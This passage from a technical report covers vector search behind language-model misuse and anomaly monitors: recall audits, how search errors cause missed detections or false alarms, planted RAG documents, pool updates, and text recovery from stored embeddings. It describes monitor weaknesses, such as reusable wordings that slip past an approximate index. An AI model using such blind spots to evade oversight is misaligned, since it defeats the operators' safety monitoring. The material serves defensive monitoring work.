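A value close to 1 means that the k-th neighbour is hardly closer than a typical stored vector, which makes it hard to find. The exact search already computes these distances, so the measure takes almost no extra computation. In Loh and Lee's experiments, it predicted the search time of individual queries better than the other difficulty measures they tried. The operator can then report recall separately for the hardest tenth of queries.

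Ceccarello and colleagues offer two ways to generate hard queries when the sample has too few. One moves a vector by random steps until its relative contrast falls within a chosen range, and the other follows the gradient of relative contrast. These vectors are useful for stress-testing an index, but there may be no text a user could send that would produce them, so failures on them should be counted separately from failures on real prompts.

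Finally, the operator should check that the audit can detect a bad index. Loh and Lee weakened the safety margins in their index on artificial data so that the expected failure rate rose from about 1% to 2% and then 5%. They measured rates of 1.9–2.0% and 4.7–4.9%. The operator can search fewer partitions in an IVF index, or shorten the search list in a graph index, and confirm that the measured failures increase.

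### How many queries to test

Suppose the index fails completely on a share p of the queries in a group. The chance that n independent test queries include no failures is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

With no failures in 300 queries, the true rate could still be 1%. If the audit finds some failures, the limit is higher and the operator needs more queries to establish the same bound:

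| Failures found | Upper limit on the rate | Queries needed for a 1% limit | Queries needed for a 0.1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 / n | 470 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3 / n | 630 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5 / n | 1,050 | 10,500 |

In the running example, a 0.1% limit would allow failed searches for up to 26 misuse queries a day.

The smallest sample that can establish a limit on the failure rate is often too small in practice. An index with a true failure rate of 0.05% meets a 0.1% target, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 queries without a failure. An operator should choose a larger sample size in advance, because adding queries until the index passes would invalidate the calculation.

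Testing many groups also requires more queries per group. Each limit has a 5% chance of being wrong, so with 20 groups the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 64%. To keep the total chance below 5%, the operator can allow each group 0.25%, which raises the limit for a group without failures from 3/n to about 6/n. A 0.1% limit then takes about 6,000 queries per group.

The formula assumes that the test queries are independent. If testers produce 3,000 prompts by rewording 30 attacks, rewordings of the same attack may succeed or fail together, and the effective sample size could be closer to 30. Repeating the same prompt adds no information, because an ordinary index with fixed settings normally returns the same result each time. For rare languages, collecting enough independent prompts may be harder than running the searches. An operator who has only 300 prompts in a language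 can't claim a failure rate below 1%, even if the index misses none of them.

Even a large audit puts an upper bound only on the average failure rate for queries like those in the sample. That bound doesn't apply to an attacker who finds wordings that get through and reuses them. In one of Loh and Lee's tests, IVF settings chosen to return exact results for every calibration query still returned inexact results for 17 of 1,000 test queries, and those 17 would fail every time when repeated.

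### Fixing a group that fails

If a group of queries fails the recall test, the operator can add some of them to the tuning set and test the new setting on others from the same group. The new setting usually searches more of the pool for all traffic, and even that may not be enough. When Mahdizadeh Shahri and colleagues made the HNSW search list eight times as long, search recall rose from 0.32 to 0.70 in a weak group and from 0.90 to 0.97 in a strong one. They then built a system that gives weak groups more search effort and strong groups less. With this system, 8% to 47% more queries met the recall target than with the best single setting at the same throughput.

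Another option is to add links to the graph. Jaiswal and colleagues used a sample of real queries, 1% to 2% as large as the pool, to connect stored vectors that were neighbours of the same query. On text-to-image search, this raised search recall by 4 to 10 percentage points at the same speed. Hua and colleagues added links only where a past query's neighbours were poorly connected. At a search recall of 99%, their index was up to 6.9 times as fast as HNSW on out-of-distribution queries.

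Both methods depend on future queries resembling past ones. On the e-commerce platform that Hua and colleagues studied, about 10% of queries in a later period were far from the earlier ones, even though no one was trying to evade the search.

The operator could also send a weak group's queries to exact search. If the group made up 1% of the running example's traffic, searching the large pool would take about a quarter of one B300's computing capacity, though the operator would still need four B300s to hold the pool. This works for groups that the monitor can recognise before the search, such as long inputs or a particular language. It doesn't help with a new kind of attack that looks like ordinary traffic until the search is done. For such attacks, the operator needs exact search on all traffic or an index with a per-query guarantee, such as PQR-Search.

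## How search errors become missed misuse and false alarms

When a search misses a stored vector, the query can appear farther from the pool than it is. A misuse matcher then raises too few alarms, while an anomaly detector raises too many. In the running example, this could cause a few hundred to several thousand missed detections a day, or hundreds of thousands of extra false alarms.

### Why a missed neighbour only adds distance

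Let d₁ ≤ d₂ ≤ … ≤ d_N be the true distances from a query to the N stored vectors. An approximate search returns k different vectors, and the monitor computes their exact distances and sorts them as e₁ ≤ e₂ ≤ … ≤ e_k. These vectors are a selection from the pool, and the i-th smallest distance in a selection is never smaller than the i-th smallest in the whole pool. So

eᵢ ≥ dᵢ, for every i from 1 to k

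Misuse matching raises an alarm when the distance to the nearest example found by approximate search is below the threshold. Exact search would raise the same alarm, because the true nearest example is at least as close. Search errors in misuse matching can therefore cause missed detections but can't add false alarms.

Anomaly detection raises an alarm when e_k exceeds the threshold. Whenever d_k exceeds it, e_k does too, so every alarm that exact search would raise still occurs. Search errors can only add alarms, and nearly all the added alarms are false because nearly all queries are harmless.

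Many search misses don't change the monitor's decision. In the two-dimensional example, query A has two normal points at a distance of 0.50. If the search misses one of them, the second-nearest distance rises to 1.12, still far below the threshold of 3. A miss changes the decision only when the vector that replaces the missed one is on the other side of the threshold.

The rule assumes that the threshold and the pool stay the same and that the returned vectors are all different. An index that keeps copies of a vector in several partitions might return two of them, which can make the k-th distance too small. If a search returns fewer than k vectors, the software has to treat the missing distances as infinite, because filling them in with zeros would make a failed search look like a perfect match.

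### From search failures to alarm rates

For misuse matching, let t be the detection rate with exact search. Let u be the share of those detections for which the approximate search returns nothing within the threshold. The new detection rate is

t′ = t × (1 − u)

With t at 90%, exact search catches 23,328 of the running example's 25,920 daily misuse queries.

| Share of detections lost (u) | Detection rate | Extra missed queries a day |
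|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89.1% | 233 |
| 4.8% | 85.7% | 1,120 |
| 8.2% | 82.6% | 1,913 |
| 20% | 72.0% | 4,666 |

The two middle rows use rates of complete failure from two tests. Wang and colleagues found one rate for DiskANN on web questions, and Loh and Lee found the other for HNSW on copied images. Neither test used misuse prompts, so the rates only indicate what is plausible.

For anomaly detection, let f be the false-positive rate with exact search. Let v be the share of the remaining harmless queries that search errors push over the threshold. Then

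f′ = f + (1 − f) × v

If v is 0.01%, the monitor raises about 259,000 more false alarms a day. For an operator whose false-positive rate was 0.001%, daily false alarms rise from 26,000 to 285,000. If the monitor detects 90% of misuse, the share of alarms that are correct falls from 47% to 8%.

Search errors can easily push 0.01% of queries over the threshold if the failures are concentrated. Suppose one query in 1,000 is in a language that the index handles badly, and search errors push 10% of those queries over the threshold. Those queries alone would produce all 259,000 extra alarms, and every one would affect users of that language.

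Random misses do much less damage. If a search misses half of the neighbours at random, the tenth vector it returns is about the twentieth-nearest. In data with intrinsic dimension D, the distance to the j-th neighbour grows roughly as j^(1/D), so the score rises by a factor of 2^(1/D). *ANN Search* measured intrinsic dimensions between 7 and 32 on its datasets, which gives an increase of 2% to 10%. Only queries close to the threshold would cross it. For example, with a threshold distance of 0.80 and an error of at most 2%, a harmless query can cause a new false alarm only if its true distance is between 0.784 and 0.80. An operator can count such queries in a sample scored by exact search.

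A failed graph search can return vectors from an unrelated region, which can push even an ordinary query over the threshold. Two indexes with the same average search recall can therefore cause very different numbers of false alarms.

### Scores that can err in both directions

The rule fails for any score that uses more than the distances to the returned vectors, such as a vote among labelled neighbours. Suppose again that a query's three nearest examples are a misuse example at distance 0.1 and harmless ones at 0.2 and 0.25, and that the fourth-nearest is a harmless one at 0.3.

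| Search result | Misuse score |
|---|---|
| All three neighbours found | 0.53 |
| Misuse example missed | 0.00 |
| Harmless example at 0.2 missed | 0.58 |

With a threshold of 0.55, the monitor raises no alarm under exact search, but it does if the search misses the harmless example. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 makes it raise an alarm under exact search, but not if the search misses the misuse example. Search errors also affect the neighbour ranks in Manifold Trajectory Kinetics. If the search misses two malicious prompts that are closer than the first harmless one, the harmless prompt's rank improves from 3 to 1.

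Small losses in recall can often change a summary of the retrieved items. Loh and Lee compared the top five tags among the retrieved items with those from exact search. The tags differed for up to 27% of queries when indexes were tuned to an average recall of 0.99, and in at most 0.04% of trials with PQR-Search. A vote between two classes is coarser than a list of five tags, so search errors would probably change fewer alarms.

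These errors may help or hurt an attacker. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) examines defences for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers using documents it looks up. An attacker who plants a document places it very close to the expected query, so an approximate search still finds it while missing some legitimate documents. If two of ten retrieved documents are planted and the search misses four of the others, the planted share rises from 20% to 33%. A detector that looks for a suspicious share of similar documents would then give the same attack a different score.

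Local outlier factor (LOF) divides the average density around a query's neighbours by the density around the query itself. A missed neighbour usually lowers the query's own density, which raises the score. But the search can also lower the score by substituting neighbours from a sparser region. For example, the earlier query lies 0.5 from a dense group of software requests, where the density is 10. Its own density is 2, so its LOF is 5. If the search misses that group and returns short-story requests 0.6 away, where the density is 2, the query's density becomes 1/0.6 = 1.67. Its LOF then falls to 1.2, so an obvious anomaly scores like an ordinary query.

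LOF can also be wrong because of errors made before any query arrives. An operator who computes the stored vectors' densities with an approximate search may underestimate them. Halving the estimated density of the software requests would reduce the LOF in this example from 5 to 2.5.

Distances estimated from compressed vectors can also be too large or too small. With many stored vectors, underestimates matter more, because the monitor picks the closest match. Suppose a misuse matcher has a similarity threshold of 0.9 and uses 1-bit codes whose error has a standard deviation of 0.005. A harmless query has a similarity of 0.89 to each of 100 stored attacks. Each estimate has a 2.3% chance of exceeding 0.9, and if the errors are independent, there is a 90% chance that at least one does and causes a false alarm. In anomaly detection, the same effect makes queries look closer to normal traffic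 than they are, which hides anomalies.

Re-ranking restores exact distances, so the one-way rule applies again.

| Score | Can search errors add misses? | Can they add false alarms? |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse matching, exact distances | yes | no |
| Anomaly detection by k-th distance, exact distances | no | yes |
| Vote among labelled neighbours | yes | yes |
| Local outlier factor | yes | yes |
| Either method with estimated distances | yes | yes |

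### Storing several examples of one attack

A misuse matcher needs to find only one stored example within the threshold, so storing extra examples of an attack provides some protection against search errors. If m examples lie within the threshold and the search misses each independently with probability p, it misses all of them with probability p^m. When p is 10%, having three examples within the threshold instead of one reduces the chance of a missed detection from 10% to 0.1%.

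In practice, misses are concentrated in a minority of queries. If each of ten neighbours had an independent 10% chance of being missed, a search would miss all ten for one query in 10 billion. DiskANN, with the same average search recall of 0.9, missed all ten for nearly one query in 20. It found all ten for 77% of queries, compared with the 35% expected if misses were independent.

Search errors tend to affect similar examples together because an index stores them in similar ways. A partition index usually puts near-copies in one partition, which the search either visits or skips. In a graph index, near-copies often link mainly to one another, so a search that doesn't reach one may not reach any. Near-copies also get nearly identical 1-bit codes, with nearly identical errors.

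A simple model adds a probability c that the search fails for all the examples at once:

chance of losing every match = c + (1 − c) × p^m

| Examples within the threshold | Independent misses (p = 10%) | With a 1% chance of joint failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.0% |

After the third example, more copies hardly help. Paraphrases and translations are better than near-copies because they are more likely to fall into different partitions, but they must still lie within the threshold of the queries they are meant to catch.

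Searching a second index can find matches that the first one misses. PQR-Search's guarantee depends on a random rotation, so two indexes with separately drawn rotations and a 1% failure limit would both fail on a given query at most 0.01% of the time. Searching both doubles the computation. HNSW graph indexes can also vary between builds. *On the Design of Scalable Outlier Detection Methods* (Okkels, Aumüller and Zimek, 2024) reports that building them on several processor cores at once produced slightly different graphs, with different detection quality at the same settings. Two HNSW graphs might still fail on the same hard queries, so an operator would have to measure how much a second one helps.

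### Rechecking alarms with exact search

In anomaly detection by k-th distance, approximate search flags every query that exact search would flag, plus some extras. An operator can remove every false alarm that search errors add by running exact search on the flagged queries alone. This leaves the same alarms that exact search would have raised on all traffic.

Outlier researchers have long used this method. *Good and Bad Neighborhood Approximations for Outlier Detection Ensembles*, by Kirner, Schubert and Zimek, describes it as a filter. If the approximate distance is too small for a point to be a top outlier, the true distance must be too, so the program can skip the exact search for that point.

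The recheck takes little compute when alarms are rare. In the example with 285,000 false alarms and 23,000 correct ones, it takes fewer than four exact searches a second. Each search reads the whole large pool, so together they read about 3 TB a second. The eight B300s that run the partition index described earlier could also run the recheck, because they already hold the full vectors and the index uses only about half of their combined bandwidth of 64 TB a second. The operator would get the same alarms as a $2.5 million exact search for about $350,000 a year.

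Search errors in misuse matching can't be corrected with as little compute, because a missed match produces no alarm to recheck. Finding every missed match would require an exact search for nearly all traffic. An operator can recover some by running exact searches on near misses, such as queries whose best returned similarity is between 0.8 and 0.9. If these make up 1% of traffic, the exact searches need about a quarter of one B300's computing capacity. This recovers a missed match only when the original search returned something almost as close, not when it ended up in an unrelated region.

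### Resetting the threshold

An operator who can't recheck alarms can set the threshold in the usual way, but using approximate scores from the production index. The sample of harmless queries must come from outside the pool, because a stored query would match its own copy at distance 0.

Resetting the threshold fully corrects an error that affects every query equally. If the search makes all distances 5% too large, a threshold 5% higher gives the same alarms as before, because the order of the scores hasn't changed.

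Recalibrating the alert threshold can't correct the ranking of queries when search errors affect some queries more than others. Suppose search failures give 0.01% of harmless queries very high anomaly scores, and the operator permits a false-positive rate of 0.001%. To stay within that limit, the operator must set the threshold above at least nine-tenths of the inflated scores. The monitor then misses any attack that scores below the threshold, even if exact search would have clearly separated it from normal traffic.

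In misuse matching, search errors reduce the false-positive rate, so the operator can lower the similarity threshold until the rate returns to its permitted level. Suppose a query matches a stored attack with a similarity of 0.93, but the search misses that attack and returns another at 0.88. Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.87 recovers the detection. If the best returned similarity is 0.40, no usable threshold will recover it. The operator also can't lower the threshold much if the search rarely misses the matches that cause false alarms.

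Separate thresholds for weak groups can stop one language from using up the whole alarm budget. They don't improve detection within a weak group, because its harmless queries and attacks both have inflated scores. A better index or an exact search for that group would fix the cause.

### Outlier studies in which low search recall did no harm

Several studies found that detectors work well even when the search is very inaccurate. Kirner and colleagues go furthest, arguing that some search errors improve detection. They tested LOF on colour histograms of 75,000 images, with 27 numbers per image. Exact neighbour search took about 98% or more of LOF's running time, so they had good reason to try a faster, approximate search.

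They built ensembles, which average the scores from many approximate searches, using three search methods. One method sorted the images along a Z-order curve, a path that winds through the whole space, and treated images close together on the path as neighbours. Its average search recall was only 0.33 to 0.37, yet its ensembles had a higher ROC-AUC than exact LOF. LSH found most of the true neighbours, but its ensembles didn't beat exact LOF. Neither did those built with NN-Descent, which refines random neighbourhoods step by step.

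Kirner and colleagues think this happens because the curve's errors increase the contrast between outliers and normal points. When the search misses a neighbour inside a dense cluster, it finds another point almost as close. Around an outlier, the replacement is much farther away, so the outlier's score rises more. They note that a search with a recall of zero could in theory identify every outlier.

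The same effect would be harmful in chatbot traffic, where many harmless queries also lie in sparse regions. Inflating their distances makes a rare language or an unusual document format look more suspicious. The experiment also used only one dataset with few dimensions, and the authors call their results preliminary. The benefit came from averaging many varied searches, while a monitor would normally run one.

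Okkels and colleagues tested HNSW, which is closer to what an operator would use. They computed k-th neighbour scores and LOF from its approximate results and found that detection stayed robust even when the returned neighbours were far from the true ones. Methods that derive outlier scores directly from the graph's structure varied much more in quality. This is good evidence that an anomaly detector can tolerate ordinary HNSW errors when the goal is to rank outliers, but it doesn't show how many false alarms a fixed threshold would produce across billions of queries.

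### Searching a smaller pool exactly

An operator can also save money by keeping a random sample of the pool and searching it exactly. This predictably lowers search recall relative to the full pool, because every stored vector is equally likely to be missing.

When Sun and colleagues cut their ImageNet pool to 1% of its size and k from 1,000 to 10, the detection rate at a 5% false-positive rate fell from 61.5% to 60.8% with contrastive training and rose from 45.3% to 45.7% with standard training. The search added about 3 milliseconds per image with the full pool and no measurable time with the reduced pool.

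In the running example, this would replace the large pool with the small one and cut the cost of exact search from $2.5 million to $88,000 a year. But ImageNet has 1,000 kinds of image in similar numbers, so even 1% of the pool contained about 13 examples of each. Many kinds of chatbot use are far rarer than that.

Random sampling is least reliable for uses that are barely common enough to count as normal. A harmless use that makes up 1.5 queries in 100,000 has about 1,500 examples in the large pool, well above k = 1,000. In the small pool it has 15 on average, but a 7% chance of having fewer than the 10 it needs. All of its nearly 39,000 daily queries could then set off false alarms until the operator draws a new sample. *Linear-time Outlier Detection via Sensitivity* (2016) notes more generally that a sampled neighbour score may be right on average, but that controlling its variance is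 critical.

Sugiyama and Borgwardt, in *Rapid Distance-Based Outlier Detection via Sampling*, used far smaller samples. They picked 20 points at random from each dataset and scored every object by its distance to the nearest of them. Across 16 datasets, this method averaged a PR-AUC of 0.534, compared with 0.453 for the exact distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour. It scored more than five million objects in a few seconds.

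One dataset, Record, accounts for about 70% of that gap. The sample scored 0.933 on it, and the exact method scored 0.002. Without Record, the sample averages 0.51 and the exact method 0.48. The sample did clearly worse on KDD1999, the dataset closest to misuse detection, scoring 0.611 compared with 0.768 for the exact method. KDD1999 consists of network traffic with intrusions as the outliers.

Sugiyama and Borgwardt explain why a small sample can beat the whole dataset. Let α be the share of the data that lies farther than some distance δ from an outlier, and let β be the share that lies outside a given cluster of normal points, all within δ of one another. With s sampled points, the outlier scores higher than everything in that cluster with a probability of at least

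α^s × (1 − β^s)

The first factor is the chance that the sample contains nothing close to the outlier. The second is the chance that it includes at least one point from the cluster. As the sample grows, the first falls and the second rises. With α = 0.99 and β = 0.5, the probability is highest at a sample size of 6, where it is about 93%.

In these datasets, outliers are often common enough to be one another's neighbours, which makes them look normal in an exact search. About one object in seven in KDD1999 is an outlier, but a small sample contains few of them.

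By the same formula, a sample of 20 points would be too small for a chatbot. If a harmless kind of use makes up one query in 10,000, the sample has only a 0.2% chance of including it, so thousands of such uses would look anomalous.

Their comparison of two sampling methods is more useful for choosing a search. Drawing a new sample for every object, instead of using one sample for all of them, lowered the average PR-AUC to 0.410. On KDD1999, the PR-AUC with new samples was 0.081. One fixed sample means that all objects are scored against the same data. With new samples, each score has its own random error, and among millions of normal objects, some will get a very high score by chance. A monitor that handles 2.6 billion harmless queries a day is even more exposed to these errors.

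Random sampling is a poor way to save money on misuse matching. If the operator keeps a random quarter of the pool, an attack with one stored example has a 75% chance of having none left, and an attack with five has a 24% chance. The misuse pool is also usually the smaller one, so the operator would save little.

### Measuring distance errors instead of missed neighbours

*ANN Search* argues that search recall makes approximate search look worse than it is, because it counts a returned vector as wrong even if it is almost as close as the true neighbour. It proposes the average distance ratio instead:

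ratio = (1/k) × (e₁/d₁ + e₂/d₂ + … + e_k/d_k)

A perfect search has a ratio of 1, and larger values mean the returned vectors are too far away. The paper reports the inverse, so 1 is still the best score but lower is worse. With k = 100, HNSW needed on average about nine times as many distance computations to reach a search recall of 0.95 as to reach an inverse ratio of 0.95.

The paper then tested whether low search recall affects task results. When search recall fell from 1.0 to 0.4 on four image collections, the share of 100 neighbours with the correct label fell by less than 6%. In RAG tests with ten retrieved passages, a language model's grades for the answers changed by at most about 1.5%. The inverse ratio also stayed close to 1, so it predicted these results much better than search recall did.

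These results come from simulated search errors. To lower search recall, the researchers replaced some of the true neighbours with the next-nearest items in the collection, which are the mildest errors possible. On datasets built to defeat graph indexes, Indyk and Xu found very high distance ratios unless the search list was at least 10% as long as the dataset. They had adjusted the datasets to magnify the ratio, so typical failures should be less severe. *ANN Search* also reports that when Wang and colleagues ran a complete RAG system, indexes with similar average search recall produced answers of noticeably different quality.

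The distance ratio is still a better measure than search recall for a monitor that scores queries by distance. An inverse ratio of 0.95 means distances are about 5% too large. If the misuse threshold is a similarity of 0.9, a uniform error of that size would miss only matches whose true similarity is between 0.90 and 0.91, and resetting the threshold would recover them.

But the average over queries can hide serious failures, just as average search recall can. If 1% of queries get double the correct distance and the rest are exact, the average ratio is 1.01, which looks nearly perfect. In the running example, though, 26 million queries a day would have doubled distances. The operator should look at the largest ratios, and especially at how many queries cross the threshold.

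### What ROC-AUC can hide

Most of the evidence that approximation does no harm comes from ranking measures such as ROC-AUC. ROC-AUC compares random pairs of one misuse query and one harmless query, so it weights every harmless query equally, but a monitor's false-positive rate depends only on the few harmless queries with the highest scores.

Suppose an anomaly detector catches 90% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 0.001%, and search failures then push the scores of 0.01% of harmless queries above those of every attack. The ROC-AUC falls by at most 0.0001, because the failures affect only one in 10,000 of its comparisons between attacks and harmless queries. But keeping the false-positive rate at 0.001% now requires a threshold above every attack's score, so the detection rate drops to zero.

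This is the worst case, but milder versions would not show up in the published results. Sun and colleagues used a 5% false-positive rate, which the same failures would raise to 5.01%. PR-AUC is more sensitive to false alarms, but only in proportion to how rare the outliers are. When one object in seven is an outlier, as in KDD1999, raising the false-positive rate by 0.01 percentage points barely changes PR-AUC.

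Lost detections in misuse matching are easier to see. If the search loses 20% of the misuse queries it would otherwise have detected, and those queries score like ordinary harmless ones, ROC-AUC falls by nearly 0.1. A loss of 1% would lower it by only about 0.005, too little to distinguish from chance on a small test set.

### Testing the effect directly

No published study appears to have measured how approximate search changes the detection rate or false-positive rate of a language-model misuse monitor. The misuse matchers described earlier mostly use pools small enough for exact search. *TriShieldRAG* deals with planted documents, Loh and Lee's copy-detection test uses images, and the outlier studies mostly use small or low-dimensional datasets. These studies provide evidence for the direction of the errors, but no reliable estimate of their size for misuse prompts.

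An operator can measure how often search errors change the alarm decision by running the same queries through exact and approximate search at the same threshold and comparing the results. For anomaly detection, this doesn't require labels, because a flag raised only by the approximate search is a search error whatever the query contains. If the decision changes for none of 300,000 randomly chosen live queries, the operator can be 95% confident that search errors add at most 0.001 percentage points to the false-positive rate. In the running example, that is still up to 26,000 false alarms a day. The exact searches would take less than five minutes at the computing speed of one B300, on hardware with enough memory to hold the pool.

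To audit search recall for misuse matching, the operator needs a large enough set of misuse queries that exact search detects. Live traffic can't easily supply them, since a random sample of 300,000 queries would contain about three cases of misuse.

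## Updating the pool and protecting its data

In the running example, recomputing the large pool for a new model version costs $7,000 to $14,000, compared with $2.5 million a year for searching it exactly. But the operator needs the original texts, and rules on user data often require deleting those within 30 days. Four kinds of event force work on the pool:

| Event | Work |
|---|---|
| New kind of misuse | Add examples and check them for false alarms |
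| Expired or deleted user data | Remove vectors and maintain the index |
| Change in traffic | Replace old entries and reset the threshold |
| New version of the deployed model | Recompute every activation (embeddings stay valid) |

### Adding a new kind of misuse

A matcher can cover a new kind of misuse as soon as someone has collected examples. The operator encodes the examples, counts how many harmless queries each would flag, and adds those that flag few to the pool. Comparing 30 new examples with 10 million stored harmless queries takes one B300 a fraction of a second. TikTok used this method to cover new video trends within a day.

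Retraining a classifier takes longer than updating the pool, but automation has narrowed the gap. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail from the security company Sangfor that uses a 1.7-billion-parameter language model to screen conversations. When staff confirm a new threat, they supply a description and at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 harmful and harmless training texts. After automatic checks, Sangfor trains a new guardrail from the base model, using the data from all rounds so far.

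A round takes about 16 hours: 2 for staff work, 5 for writing the data, 3 for checking it and 6 for training. Some rounds need 8 more hours of training. The manual process took 40 to 90 hours. In two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats, and staff took over the other after two failed attempts.

The retrained models were much better at detecting the new threats. For misinformation about territorial sovereignty, F1 rose from 22% to 99%. The final model also scored 92% to 97% on versions of published attacks that Sangfor had not trained it on. However, it would raise too many false alarms for the running example. On a gambling test, the version trained for that threat flagged 1.5% of harmless conversations, which would mean 39 million false alarms a day.

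Ming and colleagues argue that stored attacks generalise weakly to variants, but they did not test a matcher. A matcher could still monitor for the threat during the 14 hours or more between confirming it and finishing the new model, because it can use the same 30 examples.

Sangfor also uses anomaly detection to find threats that nobody has named. The system embeds each conversation and averages its cosine distance to the 10 nearest training examples. The threshold is the 99th percentile of that score among the training examples. If live traffic resembled the training data, about 1% of it would exceed the threshold, or 26 million queries a day in the running example. Staff see only clusters of at least 30 conversations. Even so, Ming and colleagues report that missing categories are found mainly through customers.

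### Keeping up with changing traffic

A pool of normal use goes out of date as people find new uses for the model. Suppose the operator replaces one-thirtieth of the large pool, about 3.3 million vectors, with a random sample of new traffic each day. A new application with 1% of traffic would have about 33,000 examples in the pool after one day. A use that makes up a millionth of traffic would take about three days to reach the ten examples it needs when k = 10. Many similar attacks would come to be treated as normal just as quickly unless someone removed them from the pool.

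A 30-day window also loses seasonal uses. Questions about tax returns may drop out of the pool months before people ask them again, and set off false alarms when they return. The operator should also reset the threshold regularly, since every replacement changes the distances. Ming and colleagues recompute their threshold after each update, so that a category the guardrail has learned no longer counts as new.

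### Deletion and search recall

Deletion is easy in exact search, because the operator can overwrite the vector. It is also fairly easy in a partition index, because no other entry depends on the deleted one. In PQR-Search, deletion marks one bit, and new vectors go into a segment separate from the main one. Loh and Lee merge the two when pending changes reach 10% of the main segment. As vectors are added and deleted, the centroids fit their partitions less well, so the operator must occasionally move centroids or split partitions.

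Graph indexes are harder to maintain. As Wu, Jin and colleagues (2026) explain in *MERIT*, each vector stores its links to others but not the links that lead to it. Finding those incoming links takes extra searches or a scan of the whole graph. Many systems therefore use soft deletion, which hides a vector from the results but leaves it in the graph. Hidden vectors still take up places in the search list, and keeping them may violate an erasure rule until the operator rebuilds the index.

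The alternative is to repair the graph around a deleted vector. *Graph-based Nearest Neighbors with Dynamic Updates via Random Walks* (2025) reports that reconnecting only the deleted vector's neighbours gives slightly better search recall than no repair. FreshDiskANN also considers the neighbours of those neighbours. On 10 million vectors, Wu and colleagues found that inserting a vector into DiskANN's type of graph took 0.072 milliseconds, while deleting one with FreshDiskANN's method took 1.009 milliseconds. Their own method deletes a vector in about the time it takes to insert one.

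Even at 1 millisecond each, a day's 3.3 million deletions would take less than an hour, though the longer vectors in the running example would slow this down. Falling search recall is the bigger concern. Loh and Lee tuned four indexes to an average search recall of 0.99 on a text-to-image collection. They then ran five rounds without retuning, each inserting 10% of the data and deleting the oldest 10%. The new vectors arrived cluster by cluster, much as a new use of a chatbot would. These are the shares of queries with search recall below 0.99, at k = 100:

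| Index | Before updates | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| IVF | 13.5% | 22.3% |
| FreshDiskANN | 13.8% | 20.0% |
| hnswlib (an HNSW library) | 11.1% | 16.7% |
| Quake (designed for updates) | 7.9% | 17.5% |

A pool with a 30-day limit replaces all its data every month, so its tuning could become outdated within weeks, though deletion alone doesn't have to cause this. When Wu and colleagues deleted half of a million-vector collection, average search recall fell from 0.996 to 0.988 with one repair method and rose from 0.995 to 0.998 with another.

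PQR-Search keeps its per-query guarantee after updates without retuning. Loh and Lee tested this on a sequence of 10 million insertions and 5.4 million deletions. PQR-Search's failure rate stayed within the limit at all 33 checks, while an IVF index tuned at the start exceeded its target failure rate by up to 4.2 times. With any other index, the operator should repeat the search-recall audit after every few days of replacements.

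### Moving to a new model version

Training does not determine which direction in a model's activations represents which idea, so two versions of a model can represent the same text differently. Suppose the old version gives two related texts the activations (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and the new version gives them (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8). The two texts have a cosine similarity of 0.8 within each version, but the first text's new activation has a similarity of 0 to its old one. A monitor that compares new activations with the old pool would therefore miss an exact copy of a stored attack.

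The coordinates of separately trained models barely align. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) compared small language models and found an average alignment score of 0.27, only slightly above the 0.25 measured after a random rotation. Two copies of the same model trained from different random seeds scored only 0.30.

A fine-tuned version starts from the old weights, so its activations may move less than those of a model trained from scratch. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested frozen probes on updated models. After fine-tuning, 43% to 54% of the probes lost at least 0.05 in ROC-AUC, compared with 1% to 3% after quantization. Realigning the activations with unlabelled text repaired all 111 failures in the repair test. These results may not carry over to a pool, because a linear probe uses one direction in the activations,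 while a distance depends on every direction.

The same limitation applies to translating old activations into the new version's space. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) fitted a rotation between pairs of models using 600 neutral sentences. On three tasks that depend only on the prompt, the transferred probes kept 94% to 99.5% of their above-chance ROC-AUC. But a rotation fitted on 600 sentences preserves distances in at most 599 dimensions, and the running example's vectors have 4,096. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026) reports 91% to 93% accuracy in retrieving matching texts across models at the final layer, but the method didn't work in the middle layers, where a monitor may take its activations.

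The reliable solution is to run every stored text through the new version. For 100 million texts of 1,000 tokens and a model like Beam, this takes

100 million × 1,000 × 46 billion = 4.6 × 10²¹ operations

At 40% of peak speed, that takes one B300 about 1,420 hours, which costs $7,100 at the reserved price. The $14,000 estimate includes the spare capacity of a live service, which a job without a deadline doesn't need. The 3,070 GPUs that read the running example's queries could finish the job in 28 minutes. The texts take up roughly 400 GB, about half as much as the vectors.

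Embeddings avoid this work because the encoder takes the text itself as input, whichever model answers it. The operator can keep using an old encoder for years. Changing the encoder still requires re-encoding the pool, since even two versions of one encoder are incompatible, as *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) shows. At the API prices the paper lists, $0.02 to $0.13 per million tokens, re-encoding the large pool would cost $2,000 to $13,000.

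*Drift-Adapter* (2025) proposes using an adapter to translate the new encoder's queries into the old encoder's embedding space, instead of re-encoding the pool. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five kinds of adapter in *When the Bill Falls* and found that nearly all did worse than keeping the old encoder. In one typical upgrade, the old encoder found 94.7% as many relevant documents as the new one, while the best adapter found 64% as many. They conclude that reusing the old index only postpones the re-encoding.

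An operator who has deleted the texts can build a new pool of normal use from live traffic with almost no extra computation. If the new version first serves 1% of the running example's traffic, it receives a million queries in an hour and 100 million in about four days. Until then, anomaly detection has no adequate pool. Misuse is too rare in live traffic to rebuild the misuse pool this way, so the operator has to keep that pool's texts.

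### What stored vectors reveal

Deleting the texts and keeping the vectors doesn't reliably protect users. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained models to reconstruct texts of 60 to 80 characters from their embeddings. These are the shares that they recovered exactly, ignoring capital letters and surrounding spaces:

| Encoder | General instructions | Health-related instructions |
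|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 24.5% | 47.4% |
| Mistral mistral-embed | 18.5% | 31.6% |
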